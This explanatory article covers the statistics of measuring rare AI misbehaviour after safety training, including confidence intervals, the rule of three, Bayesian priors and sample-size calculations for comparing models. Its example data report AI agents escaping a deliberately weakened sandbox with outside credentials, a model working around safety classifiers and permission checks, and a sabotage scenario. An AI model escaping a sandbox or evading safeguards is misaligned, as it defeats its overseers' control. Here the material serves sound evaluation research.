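# Measuring rare AI misbehaviour after safety training has brought it close to zero

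## Rare misbehaviour after safety training and how its rate is defined

Safety training is the stage of a large language model's development at which the developer tries to make unwanted behaviour unlikely. Such behaviour can include helping a user commit a crime, deceiving the user or, for an agent with access to files and tools, exceeding its authorised limits. Training often reduces the measured rate of a misbehaviour to a few percent of test runs or less. Measuring what remains is largely a statistical problem. A test of ordinary size records only a handful of cases, and chance, the choice of prompts and grading mistakes can each shift the measured rate by as much as the true rate.

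### From training to a count

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, and safety training is the part of post-training that deals with harm. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, does safety training. The model first trains on further documents, some about the company's written statement of Claude's values and some invented stories in which AI systems behave well. It then trains on example conversations with good answers to hard questions. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model responds to a variety of tasks, a scoring procedure rewards the better responses, and training makes similar responses more probable. In one of the team's experiments, a misbehaviour rate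 fell from 22% to about 1%.

A model writes its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), picking each one at random according to a set of probabilities. Safety training changes those probabilities, and it can make a harmful answer very improbable without making it impossible. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round the training. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable token, 1.6% of the requests led to a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, picking tokens at random, 74% of the requests led to at least one harmful answer. The share of answers that were harmful was far lower than 74%, because a request counts even if only one of its 10,000 answers is harmful. A request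 that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries on average has a 63% chance of producing at least one in that many.

Testers use a behavioural test to measure how often a model misbehaves. They write or collect prompts, or build scenarios for an agent to work through, and sample one or more responses from the model. Each response or agent episode that the test scores is a *trial*. A *judge* then decides whether the trial shows the misbehaviour. The judge is usually another language model with written instructions, though it can be a fixed rule or a person. A trial in which the judge records the misbehaviour is an *event*, and the result of the test is the number of events among the trials.

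Anthropic's standard test of harmful requests uses prompts covering 16 policy areas in seven languages and reports the share of prompts to which the response did not facilitate the harm, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A test for agents produces the same kind of count. In one that Anthropic ran on a later model, Mythos 5.2, the agent worked through more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and most of the tasks could not be solved without escaping it. An event was the use of credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the rate as 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

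### What the rate depends on

The *residual rate* is the true probability per trial that the misbehaviour still occurs after safety training, under a stated set of test conditions. It can't be observed directly, but it can be estimated by dividing the number of events by the number of trials. The residual rate depends on the prompts, the sampling settings and the judge as well as the model, so changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

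Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation), Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to harmful requests in 94.67% of trials, an event rate of 5.33%. On Anthropic's consumer site, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, its event rate was 0.47%, less than a tenth as high. The ranking of models can also change between settings. Opus 5 had an event rate of 3.66% without a system prompt, lower than Fable 5.1's, but 1.46% on the consumer site, which was higher.

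The wording of a request can matter much more than that. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each of a set of harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make them more effective, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to every version. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated probability of just under one in a million. The estimate was 19% for the worst of the 25 rewordings, which asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread". Morally irrelevant details of a scenario can also change the rate. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved markedly more often in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

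Sampling settings include the temperature, a number that controls how readily the model picks less probable tokens, and the random seed, which starts the sequence of random draws. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small models at four temperatures with five seeds each, and a judge labelled every response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 settings. Some of that variation came from the judge, but the variation also grew with temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label changed between seeds for 5.1% of requests at temperature zero and 23.6% at temperature one.

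*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) kept the responses and the judging model fixed and varied only the judge's instructions, using 12 versions that shared one definition of harm. The measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3. For MiniMax M2, the safest of the six models in the study, it ranged from zero to 4.2%, so whether the model appeared to give any harmful responses depended on which version the judge used. Zhang had no human labels to show which version was most accurate. Part of the difficulty is deciding what should count as harmful. Anthropic deliberately grades its harmful-request test strictly, and many of the responses its judge flagged discouraged drug use but then gave procedural detail. A more lenient definition would have produced a lower rate from the same responses.

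A residual rate also depends on which prompts it covers. It can be the average probability of an event over these 500 prompts, or over all the prompts of this kind that the testers might have used. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly distinguishes in its report AI 800-3 between a model's accuracy on a benchmark and its generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of questions that the benchmark represents. People who rely on a safety test mostly want the wider average, which is harder to estimate.

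### Why very small rates matter

Angell and colleagues calculate that if users send a model one million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, the model produces one harmful output a day on average. Because these outputs occur by chance, about 37% of days would have none. At a billion queries a day, the average is a thousand. At the same rate, a test of 500 queries would have about a one-in-2,000 chance of recording any harmful output.

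Developers encounter behaviour in this range. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Even at a rate of 0.01%, a 500-trial test under identical conditions would record no cases about 95% of the time.

However, multiplying the rate by the number of queries is valid only when the rate was measured on the same kind of traffic. A test made up of harmful requests has a far higher share of dangerous prompts than ordinary use, so a residual rate of 1% on such a test does not imply 10,000 harmful outputs per million everyday queries.

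### The binomial model

The usual mathematical description of an event count is the binomial model, which also describes the number of heads in a series of coin flips. If each of n trials has probability p of producing an event, the probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials are the events. The average count is n times p. Take a residual rate of 1% and 100 trials, so that the average is one event. The test will record no events 37% of the time, one event 37% of the time, two events 18% of the time and three or more 8% of the time. A tester who reports 0% and a tester who reports 3% may have tested the same model in the same way.

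The binomial model assumes that trials are independent, so that an event in one makes an event in another neither more nor less likely, and that every trial has the same probability of an event. Ten responses to a single prompt usually break the first assumption when the aim is to estimate a rate for prompts in general, because a prompt that gets one bad response is likely to get more. The second assumption can hold even though the probability may differ greatly from one wording to another. If every trial uses a fresh prompt drawn at random from a large pool, then before the draw each trial has the same probability of an event, namely the average over the pool, and the binomial model holds.

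Given this model, a count allows three standard calculations. One is a *confidence interval*, a range of rates compatible with the count. A 95% interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true rate at least 95% of the time over many repetitions of the test. For 20 events in 400 trials, the estimated rate is 5%, and a standard exact method gives a 95% interval from about 3.1% to 7.6%.

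A *significance test* measures how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if there were no real difference. Suppose two models get equal numbers of trials and all six recorded events come from one of them. If their rates were equal and small, each event would be about equally likely to come from either model, and the chance of all six coming from the same model would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when this probability is below 5%, so a split of six to none is significant but five to none, at just over 6%, is not.

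A non-significant result is weak evidence that two models misbehave at the same rate, because the test may have had little chance of finding a difference. A test's *power* is the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. If one model never misbehaves, another misbehaves in 1% of trials, and each gets 500 trials, the second model will misbehave five times on average. The difference is significant only if it misbehaves at least six times, which happens in about 38% of such tests. The other 62% miss the difference.

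Results like this are typical of the *floor*, the region near zero where a test can hardly tell one rate from another. How far the floor extends depends on the test's size and grading accuracy. With 500 trials, a model with a residual rate of 0.1% shows no events 61% of the time, and a model with twice that rate shows none 37% of the time. With 50,000 trials, the expected counts are 50 and 100, which are easy to tell apart. But more trials don't correct the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 200, a model that never misbehaves will appear to do so in about 0.5% of trials.

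### Three questions and a running example

People use the same small counts to answer different questions. One is how high a single model's residual rate could be. The answer is an *upper bound*, the highest residual rate compatible with the observed count at a stated confidence level, usually 95%. Calculating it requires trials of only that model.

Determining whether training lowered the rate requires testing the same model before and after training, with the rest of the test unchanged. The sandbox results that Help Net Security reported do not establish this, even though 3.1% is far below 39%, because Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 are separate releases and may differ in much besides their safety training. With a proper comparison and a high starting rate, a modest number of trials is enough to establish a large fall.

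It is harder to tell which of two trained models misbehaves less when both rarely misbehave. Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, at 3.1% and 3.3%, differ by about four events in 1,800 trials, if each scenario counts as one trial. A test can show conclusively that training worked on both models and still give almost no reason to prefer either.

The following invented example provides the numbers for this discussion. Two models, A and B, have gone through safety training. Testers run 500 trials on each, with the same kind of prompts, the same sampling settings and the same judge. The judge records 2 events for A and 5 for B, so the observed rates are 0.4% and 1.0%. The example assumes for now that the trials are independent and the judge makes no mistakes.

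## What a count at or near zero says about one model

Suppose a model shows no misbehaviour in 500 trials. To find the upper bound on its residual rate of misbehaviour, a tester calculates how high that rate would have to be for a count of zero to be unlikely.

### The rule of three

If the residual rate is p and the trials are independent, one trial passes without an event with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 500 trials this chance is 8% at a residual rate of 0.5%, and below 1% at a rate of 1%. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance has fallen to exactly 5%:

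(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. After 500 clean trials the upper bound is 3/500, or 0.6%.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand usually get credit for the rule, which they presented to doctors in the 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells the 1983 article's example. Radiologists had long used a contrast agent that caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients to receive a new agent had such a reaction. The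 rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's rate, so the result could not show that the new agent was even as safe as the old one. Similarly, a test that finds no misbehaviour in a new model cannot show that it misbehaves as rarely as the previous model if the previous model's rate was already below the bound.

Without the approximation, the bound is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

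For 500 trials the exact formula gives 0.597% and the 3/n shortcut gives 0.6%, so using the shortcut makes almost no difference. The shortcut is less accurate for very small tests. In a letter responding to Winkler and colleagues, Browne calculated that 3/n is 7.8% too high at 20 trials and about 2% too high at 80 (Browne and Eddings, 2002, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*). The letter misstates the exact formula, with 0.95 in place of 0.05. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the shortcut to surgeons for more than 30 cases.

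Solving the same equation for n gives the number of trials, all without an event, needed to show that the residual rate is below a given level. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 trials, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), an analysis of tests that try to provoke harmful outputs, gives 29,956 for 0.01%.

As with any confidence interval, the 95% describes how often the method's intervals would contain the true rate over many tests. The probability that this model's rate is below 0.6% also depends on how plausible the various rates were before the test, so it need not be 95%. The 0.6% is an upper bound, not an estimate of the rate, which could be far lower.

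The bound also applies to the rate, not to the number of events in the next test. A model with a residual rate of 0.6% averages three events in 500 trials, but it produces more than three in about 35% of such tests. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, criticise treating three as a limit on the count in a second test of the same size. They put the confidence in that limit between 87.5% and 93.75%, and suggest a limit of four instead. The higher figure arises because, if two equal tests of one model produce four events between them, each event is equally likely to fall in either test, so the chance that all four fall in the second is (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%.

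### Why some reports give 3.7/n

A 95% confidence interval normally has two ends, and the usual method allows a 2.5% chance of error at each. Some researchers keep the 2.5% even when there are no events, as Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) do in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. The upper end is then 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is close to 3.7/n because ln 0.025 is about −3.7.

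A rate cannot be below zero, so when no events are observed, the confidence interval can miss the true rate only if its upper limit is too low. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* (2019), part of the manual for the company's statistics program, explains that the nominal 95% interval therefore gives 97.5% confidence. The program calculates the interval this way for consistency with results that have one or more events. A user who wants 95% confidence with zero events can ask for a 90% interval.

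The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided bound changes the published figure. For 520 trials with no misbehaviour, the one-sided bound is 0.57% and the two-sided one is 0.71%. (AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts.) Anyone comparing bounds from two reports has to check that both use the same convention. The upper bounds below are one-sided at 95% except where the text gives a two-sided interval.

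### One, two or three events

When a test records events, the upper bound is the rate at which that count or a lower one would have a 5% chance. With a single event, the tester adds the chance of none to the chance of one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

For small p, the probability of seeing at most one event depends almost entirely on the average count, m = np. The equation becomes e⁻ᵐ(1 + m) = 0.05, where e is about 2.718, and its solution is m = 4.74. The upper bound for one event is therefore about 4.7/n. The same calculation gives about 6.3/n for two events and 7.8/n for three. Each count needs its own multiplier, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* lists this loss of simplicity as one of the rule of three's main shortcomings.

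Each event observed raises the number of trials needed to bound the rate below 1%, from 299 with no events to 473 with one, 628 with two and 773 with three.

In the running example, the upper bound is about three times the observed rate for model A (1.25%, from 2 events) and about twice the observed rate for model B (2.1%, from 5 events). Relative uncertainty shrinks as the number of events grows, so a rate estimated from only a few events is imprecise relative to its size, even after thousands of trials.

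### Choosing an interval

A two-sided interval also shows which rates are too low to fit the count. The standard exact method is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its lower end is the rate at which the observed count or a higher one has a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the rate at which the observed count or a lower one has a 2.5% chance. The interval is about 0.05% to 1.4% for A and about 0.3% to 2.3% for B.

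The method calculates its intervals directly from binomial probabilities, so they contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Because counts are whole numbers, the intervals usually contain the true rate more than 95% of the time and are wider on average than they need to be. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) gives formulas for the extra width and for the number of extra trials needed to offset it.

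Introductory textbooks mostly teach a simpler interval. With p̂ for the observed rate, it is

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This formula treats the observed rate as if it followed a bell curve, and it fails near zero. With no events, p̂ and the square root are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% whether there were five trials or five million. For model A, the interval runs from −0.15% to 0.95%, even though a rate cannot be negative.

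The Wilson interval fixes the formula by calculating the spread from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. It contains every rate p within 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) of p̂. With no events, its upper end is 3.84/(n + 3.84), so the interval does not shrink to a single point. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts with a standard prior distribution that represents ignorance about the rate, updates it with the count, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting distribution.

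The table gives two-sided 95% intervals for a clean test of 500 trials and for the two models in the running example.

| Method | 0 events | Model A, 2 events | Model B, 5 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook normal | 0% to 0% | −0.15% to 0.95% | 0.13% to 1.87% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 0.74% | 0.05% to 1.44% | 0.33% to 2.32% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.76% | 0.11% to 1.45% | 0.43% to 2.32% |
| Jeffreys | 0% to 0.50% | 0.08% to 1.28% | 0.38% to 2.18% |

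Running more trials does not reliably make the textbook interval more accurate. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated how often the interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. This share rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because the interval for exactly one event just reaches 0.5% at 591 trials but falls short of it at 592. A test of that size records exactly one event about 15% of the time, and the interval now misses the true rate in all of those cases. Many textbooks advise using the formula only when the expected count is at least 5, but Brown and colleagues show that even then the interval may contain the true rate only 87.5% of the time, however large the test is.

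Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same fault in tests of language models. CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve for large samples. On a real benchmark of 20 questions, some of the textbook intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%. The team then simulated tests with known true accuracies to count how often each kind of interval contained the true value. They drew 100 accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 tests for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% textbook interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones came close to their stated confidence even in small tests.

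The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points understates the problem near zero, where the formula is at its worst, because few of the simulated accuracies were in that range. At a residual rate of 0.1%, most 500-trial tests record no events, and the textbook interval misses the true rate whenever that happens. The paper's full title warns against using the method with fewer than a few hundred datapoints, but for rare misbehaviour, whether the method is reliable depends more on the number of events than on the number of trials.

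Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper–Pearson too cautious. Brown and colleagues also prefer Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of up to 40, and a simplified variant of Wilson for larger ones. But they find that the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals contain the true rate much less often at certain rates very close to zero. With 500 trials and a true rate just under 0.035%, the Wilson interval contains it only about 84% of the time, because a single event puts the interval's lower end above that rate. Kaur's template for reporting safety tests requires Clopper–Pearson. That seems the better choice for a published safety claim, because its guarantee holds whatever the true rate is.

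*PresenceBench* (2026) tests how language models adapt to a user's state. Human raters found safety failures in 13 of 360 cases, or 3.6%, with an exact interval from 1.94% to 6.10%. Among the 90 cases from Claude, they found 3 failures, or 3.3%, with an exact interval from 0.69% to 9.43%. The two rates are almost equal, but the interval for the smaller group is about twice as wide.

Nazeri and colleagues drew many answers to one fixed prompt and recalculated a 99% Clopper–Pearson interval as the answers came in. At a temperature of 0.7 they saw no harmful answers, so the lower end stayed at zero. At a temperature of 1.0 they saw four, and the ends of the interval jumped instead of narrowing steadily, so an upper bound can rise as a test continues.

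### Priors for a rate near zero

None of these confidence statements gives the probability that a model's residual rate is below some value. Bayesian statistics does, but it needs a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible rates before the test. To get the *posterior*, the distribution after the test, the tester multiplies the prior probability of each rate by the probability of the observed count at that rate, then rescales the results to add up to one.

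For event counts, statisticians usually choose a prior from the beta family, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. The prior carries about as much information as *a* + *b* earlier trials in which the event occurred *a* times. After *k* events in *n* new trials, the posterior is the beta distribution with parameters *a* + *k* and *b* + *n* − *k*.

A tester who wants the prior to affect the result as little as possible will look for one that expresses ignorance, but the bound still depends on which such prior they choose. The uniform prior, with both settings at 1, makes every rate from 0% to 100% equally probable. After 500 clean trials, it puts 95% of the posterior probability below 0.60%. The Jeffreys prior sets both at 0.5, which puts somewhat more weight near the two extremes and lowers the bound to 0.38%. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma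 prior distributions*, proposes settings of one third as a more neutral default, which gives a bound of about 0.29%. With both settings at zero, another traditional choice, a clean test yields no valid posterior.

Kerman shows that such differences persist at very low counts, although in most problems they fade as data accumulate. For any large number n of clean trials, the bound is about 3.0/n under the uniform prior and about 1.9/n under the Jeffreys prior, so the ratio between them is the same after 50,000 trials as after 500. This happens because the priors give different weight to rates very close to zero, and a clean test leaves only those rates plausible.

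The lower figure is more likely to understate the true rate. If a model's true rate were 0.4%, about 13% of 500-trial tests would find no misbehaviour, and the Jeffreys bound of 0.38% would be too low in every one of them. The rule of three's bound of 0.6% would still be above the true rate. Tuyl and colleagues note that the uniform prior is one of only two common defaults that agree with the rule of three, and they recommend it over the others.

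Winkler and colleagues argue that if supposedly uninformative priors give different answers, none of them is objective. A symmetric prior also gives even odds that the rate is above 50%, which nobody would believe of a contrast agent in medical use or of a safety-trained model. Winkler and colleagues would rather analysts use a prior that reflects what they actually know. For the new contrast agent, they chose a prior with an average rate of 0.15%, the same as the old agent's, and a 95% probability that the rate was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the posterior average was 0.022%, and 95% of the posterior probability lay below 0.11%, compared with an upper bound of 1.8% from the rule of three.

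They also argue that a "conservative" bound can make a later calculation less cautious. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The probability that she was ill depended on how often the test wrongly flags a healthy baby. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/13,000 for that rate, and using the bound as the rate makes the probability of illness just under 2%. Using one in 14,000 instead, the posterior average from a prior informed by medical advice, makes it about 5%. The upper bound overstated the test's errors and so made the illness look less likely. Similarly, a tester who used an upper bound on the judge's false positive rate to estimate how many flagged trials were genuine would get too low a number. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises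 a related problem, that combining several upper bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies.

The objection to informative priors is that, with so few events, the result depends mostly on the prior. In the contrast-agent example, the analysts had put 95% of the probability below 0.75%, less than half the rule of three's bound, before any patient received the new agent. Anyone who doubted that the new agent resembled the old one has no reason to accept the final 0.11%. Safety tests are often run because of this kind of doubt, so a developer that bases its prior on the previous model's low rate assumes much of what the test should establish.

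For this reason, Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors, so that the error bars depend on the test results and not on beliefs about the model. In *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, Semkow (2023) takes the opposite view of the classical methods. Semkow studied detectors that record no counts, found no acceptable solution in classical statistics, and concluded that the problem needs a Bayesian one.

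The disagreement is partly about how the number will be used. Someone deciding whether to release a model has to estimate how often it misbehaves, and an explicit prior is better than a hidden one. Readers of a published test have different priors, and they can apply their own if the report gives the count, the number of trials and a bound that doesn't depend on anyone's prior. Winkler and colleagues accept part of this in their reply to the letters. They want researchers to commit to a prior, but also to show how the answer changes under other reasonable ones.

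### How far a clean result should move belief

Eddings, in the other letter, suggested reporting how well each possible rate explains the data and leaving the prior out. Kaur applies much the same idea to safety tests by comparing two candidate rates. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. For a clean test it is

[(1 − higher rate)/(1 − lower rate)]ⁿ

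The odds in favour of the higher rate after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 almost rules out the higher rate.

If a model shows no misbehaviour in 520 trials and its true rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.77. Someone who began with a 50% belief in the higher rate should still give it 44%. If the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and that belief should fall from 50% to about 7%. The same result is more informative in the second case because a model with a 1% rate would average about five events in 520 trials, while a model with a 0.1% rate would average only half an event.

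Shifting the odds between rates of 1% and 0.5% by a factor of ten takes 458 clean trials. It takes 4,602 when both rates are ten times lower, and 46,049 when they are a hundred times lower. Kaur also derives how large a shift a decision requires. If releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a decision-maker who starts from even odds needs a hundredfold shift. That takes 915 clean trials for 1% against 0.5%, and 9,204 for 0.1% against 0.05%.

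In this framework, one event can count for or against a model, depending on which rates are being compared. One event in 520 trials has a likelihood ratio of 0.15 for a rate of 1% over 0.5%, so it favours the lower rate, because about five events would be expected at 1%. For 0.1% over 0.05%, the ratio is 1.54, so one event favours the higher rate, and it is stronger evidence than a clean result would have been for the lower one. Whether the model can produce the behaviour at all is a separate question, which a single reproducible event answers. A clean test provides almost no evidence on that question when the behaviour is very rare.

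Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary, and the harm rates are assumptions, not measurements of any model. All the pairs above are hard to separate because their rates differ only by a factor of two, but the same 520 clean trials favour 0.1% over 1% by about 110 to 1. The calculation also treats the trials as independent, and similar prompts would weaken the evidence.

The ratio also works for non-zero counts. It is the product of (higher rate/lower rate) for each event and (1 − higher rate)/(1 − lower rate) for each trial without one. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.33 for model A, which had 2 events in 500 trials, and 2.6 for model B, which had 5. A tester who considered only these two rates and started from even odds would put the probability of the higher rate at 25% for A and 73% for B.

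## Why two models near the floor are hard to tell apart

In the running example, the judge recorded 2 events in 500 trials for model A and 5 in 500 for model B. B's observed rate is two and a half times A's, but if the two residual rates were equal, chance would still split seven events at least this unevenly about 45% of the time. That probability, the *p-value* of the comparison, is far above the conventional 5% threshold. A larger test could show whether the rates differ, but near the floor it would need many more trials.

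### How many trials a comparison needs

Testers who plan a comparison pick a difference worth finding and calculate how many trials would give them a good chance of finding it. The usual targets are 80% power and a two-sided threshold of 5%, where "two-sided" means that either model may turn out to be the worse one. If the true residual rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of trials for each model is about

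n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold and the 0.84 to the 80% power. The square of their sum is about 7.85 when calculated from the unrounded values. The square bracket measures the chance variation that one trial of each model contributes. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference requires about four times as many trials if the variation stays the same.

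For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the bracket is 0.0099 + 0.004975 = 0.014875 and the squared difference is 0.000025. Dividing the first by the second gives 595, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 4,670 trials of each model. The table shows the same calculation for other halvings.

| True rates | Trials per model | Average events |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 | 39 and 20 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 | 46 and 23 |
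| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 | 47 and 23 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 | 47 and 24 |

At low rates, the formula for the number of trials needed from each model to detect a halving reduces to about 47 divided by the higher rate. Each time training cuts the rate tenfold, detecting the next halving therefore takes about ten times as many trials. In the Anthropic experiment, training cut a misbehaviour rate from 22% to about 1%. By the formula, 33 trials before training and 33 after are enough to detect that fall, but detecting a further halving of the remaining 1% would take about 140 times as many.

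Two models near the floor are hard to tell apart only when improvement is measured as a ratio. A gap of one percentage point takes fewer trials to detect as rates fall, because counts of rare events vary less. Telling 11% from 10% takes about 14,700 trials per model, while telling 2% from 1% takes about 2,300. When both rates are below 1%, the gap must be smaller than one point, but it can still matter. Over a million requests like those in the test, the difference between 0.1% and 0.05% is 500 harmful responses.

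A tester with a fixed number of trials can instead solve the formula for the *minimum detectable effect*, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines as the smallest difference an experiment can reliably distinguish from noise. With 500 trials per model and one model misbehaving at a rate of 1%, the other would need a rate of about 3.7% for the test to have 80% power. No rate below 1% would reach that power with 500 trials. Even if the other model never misbehaved, the power would be 38%, and raising it to 80% would take about 790 trials per model.

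The two sandbox results of 3.1% and 3.3% come from a test with about 1,800 scenarios. If those were the true rates, detecting the difference would take about 120,000 scenarios per model.

### The evidence is in the events

Once the rates are low, the average counts in the table hardly change from row to row. Detecting that one model's rate is half the other's takes roughly 47 events against 23, whether those events occur in 2,300 trials or in 47,000. When both models have the same large number of trials, the comparison depends almost entirely on how the events divide between them, because the trials without an event add almost no information.

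By the coin-flip calculation, a split of 0 against 6 events is significant (p = 0.03), but 0 against 5 is not (p = 0.06). The same calculation gives the number of events the worse-scoring model needs for any other count from the better-scoring model.

| Events for the better-scoring model | Fewest events for the other | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | undefined |
| 1 | 8 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 5.0 |
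| 3 | 12 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 15 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 23 | 2.3 |

For the difference to be significant, Model B would have needed 10 events rather than 5. If one model has exactly twice as many events as the other, the difference becomes significant only at about 28 events against 14. If a comparison produces five events or fewer in total, no split between the models is significant on this calculation, however many trials were run.

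A few more events can make a difference detectable even when one of the counts stays at zero. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small experiment that put the same 75 prompts to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in English and five other languages. It recorded no unsafe responses in English and between 5 and 8 in each of the others. The difference between English and Tagalog, which had 5, is not quite significant on a two-sided test (p = 0.06). Comparing English with all five other languages together, which had 35 unsafe responses in total, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0013. That p-value is somewhat too low, because five translations of one prompt are not five independent trials.

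Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a poor substitute for testing the difference. If one model misbehaves in 2 of 500 trials and another in 10 of 500, the exact 95% intervals are 0.05% to 1.44% and 0.96% to 3.65%. They overlap, yet the difference is significant at p = 0.04. Requiring the intervals not to overlap is much stricter than testing at the 5% level, because if the true rates were equal, both estimates would have to be wrong in opposite directions at once to separate the intervals.

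### Fisher's exact test and its alternatives

Coin-flip arithmetic is a shortcut for the most common method for small counts, Fisher's exact test. The test takes the total number of events as given. In the running example there are 7 events among 1,000 trials. If the choice of model made no difference, the 7 events would be scattered at random over the 1,000 trials, and the probability that exactly j of them fall among B's 500 is

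C(500, j) · C(500, 7 − j) / C(1000, 7)

Adding up the probabilities for j = 5, 6 and 7 gives 22.6%. Doubling that, to allow for A being the worse model, gives the p-value of 0.45.

The test is conservative, meaning that it produces false alarms less often than its nominal 5%. Choi, Blume and Dupont (2015), in *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*, attribute this mainly to counts being whole numbers, and fixing the total makes the problem worse. Seven events, for example, can split in only eight ways. If the rates are equal, a 7 to 0 split in either direction has a probability of 1.5%, and including 6 to 1 splits raises that to 12%. Only a 7 to 0 split therefore counts as significant at the 5% level, and the real false-alarm rate is 1.5%. For two models that both have a residual rate of 1%, with 500 trials each, the false-alarm rate averaged over all possible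 totals is about 2%.

Fisher's test is cautious, which reduces its power. If the true rates are 1% and 0.5%, it finds a significant difference in only about 7% of tests with 500 trials per model. Using it also raises the number of trials needed per model for this comparison from the formula's 4,670 to about 5,060.

The *mid-p* version counts only half the probability of the observed split, plus the full probability of anything more extreme. A split of 0 against 5 then has a p-value of 0.03 instead of 0.06 and becomes significant. For 2 against 5, the value falls from 0.45 to 0.29, which is still not significant. The mid-p method does not guarantee that the false-alarm rate stays below 5%, but in practice the rate rarely exceeds that limit by much. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2019) cites a study of 3,125 combinations of sample size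 and shared rate in which the false-alarm rate was typically at or below 5% in 90% to 95% of cases. With 500 trials and both models' rates at 1%, the false-alarm rate is about 4%. Power to detect the halving from 1% to 0.5% rises from 7% to about 12%.

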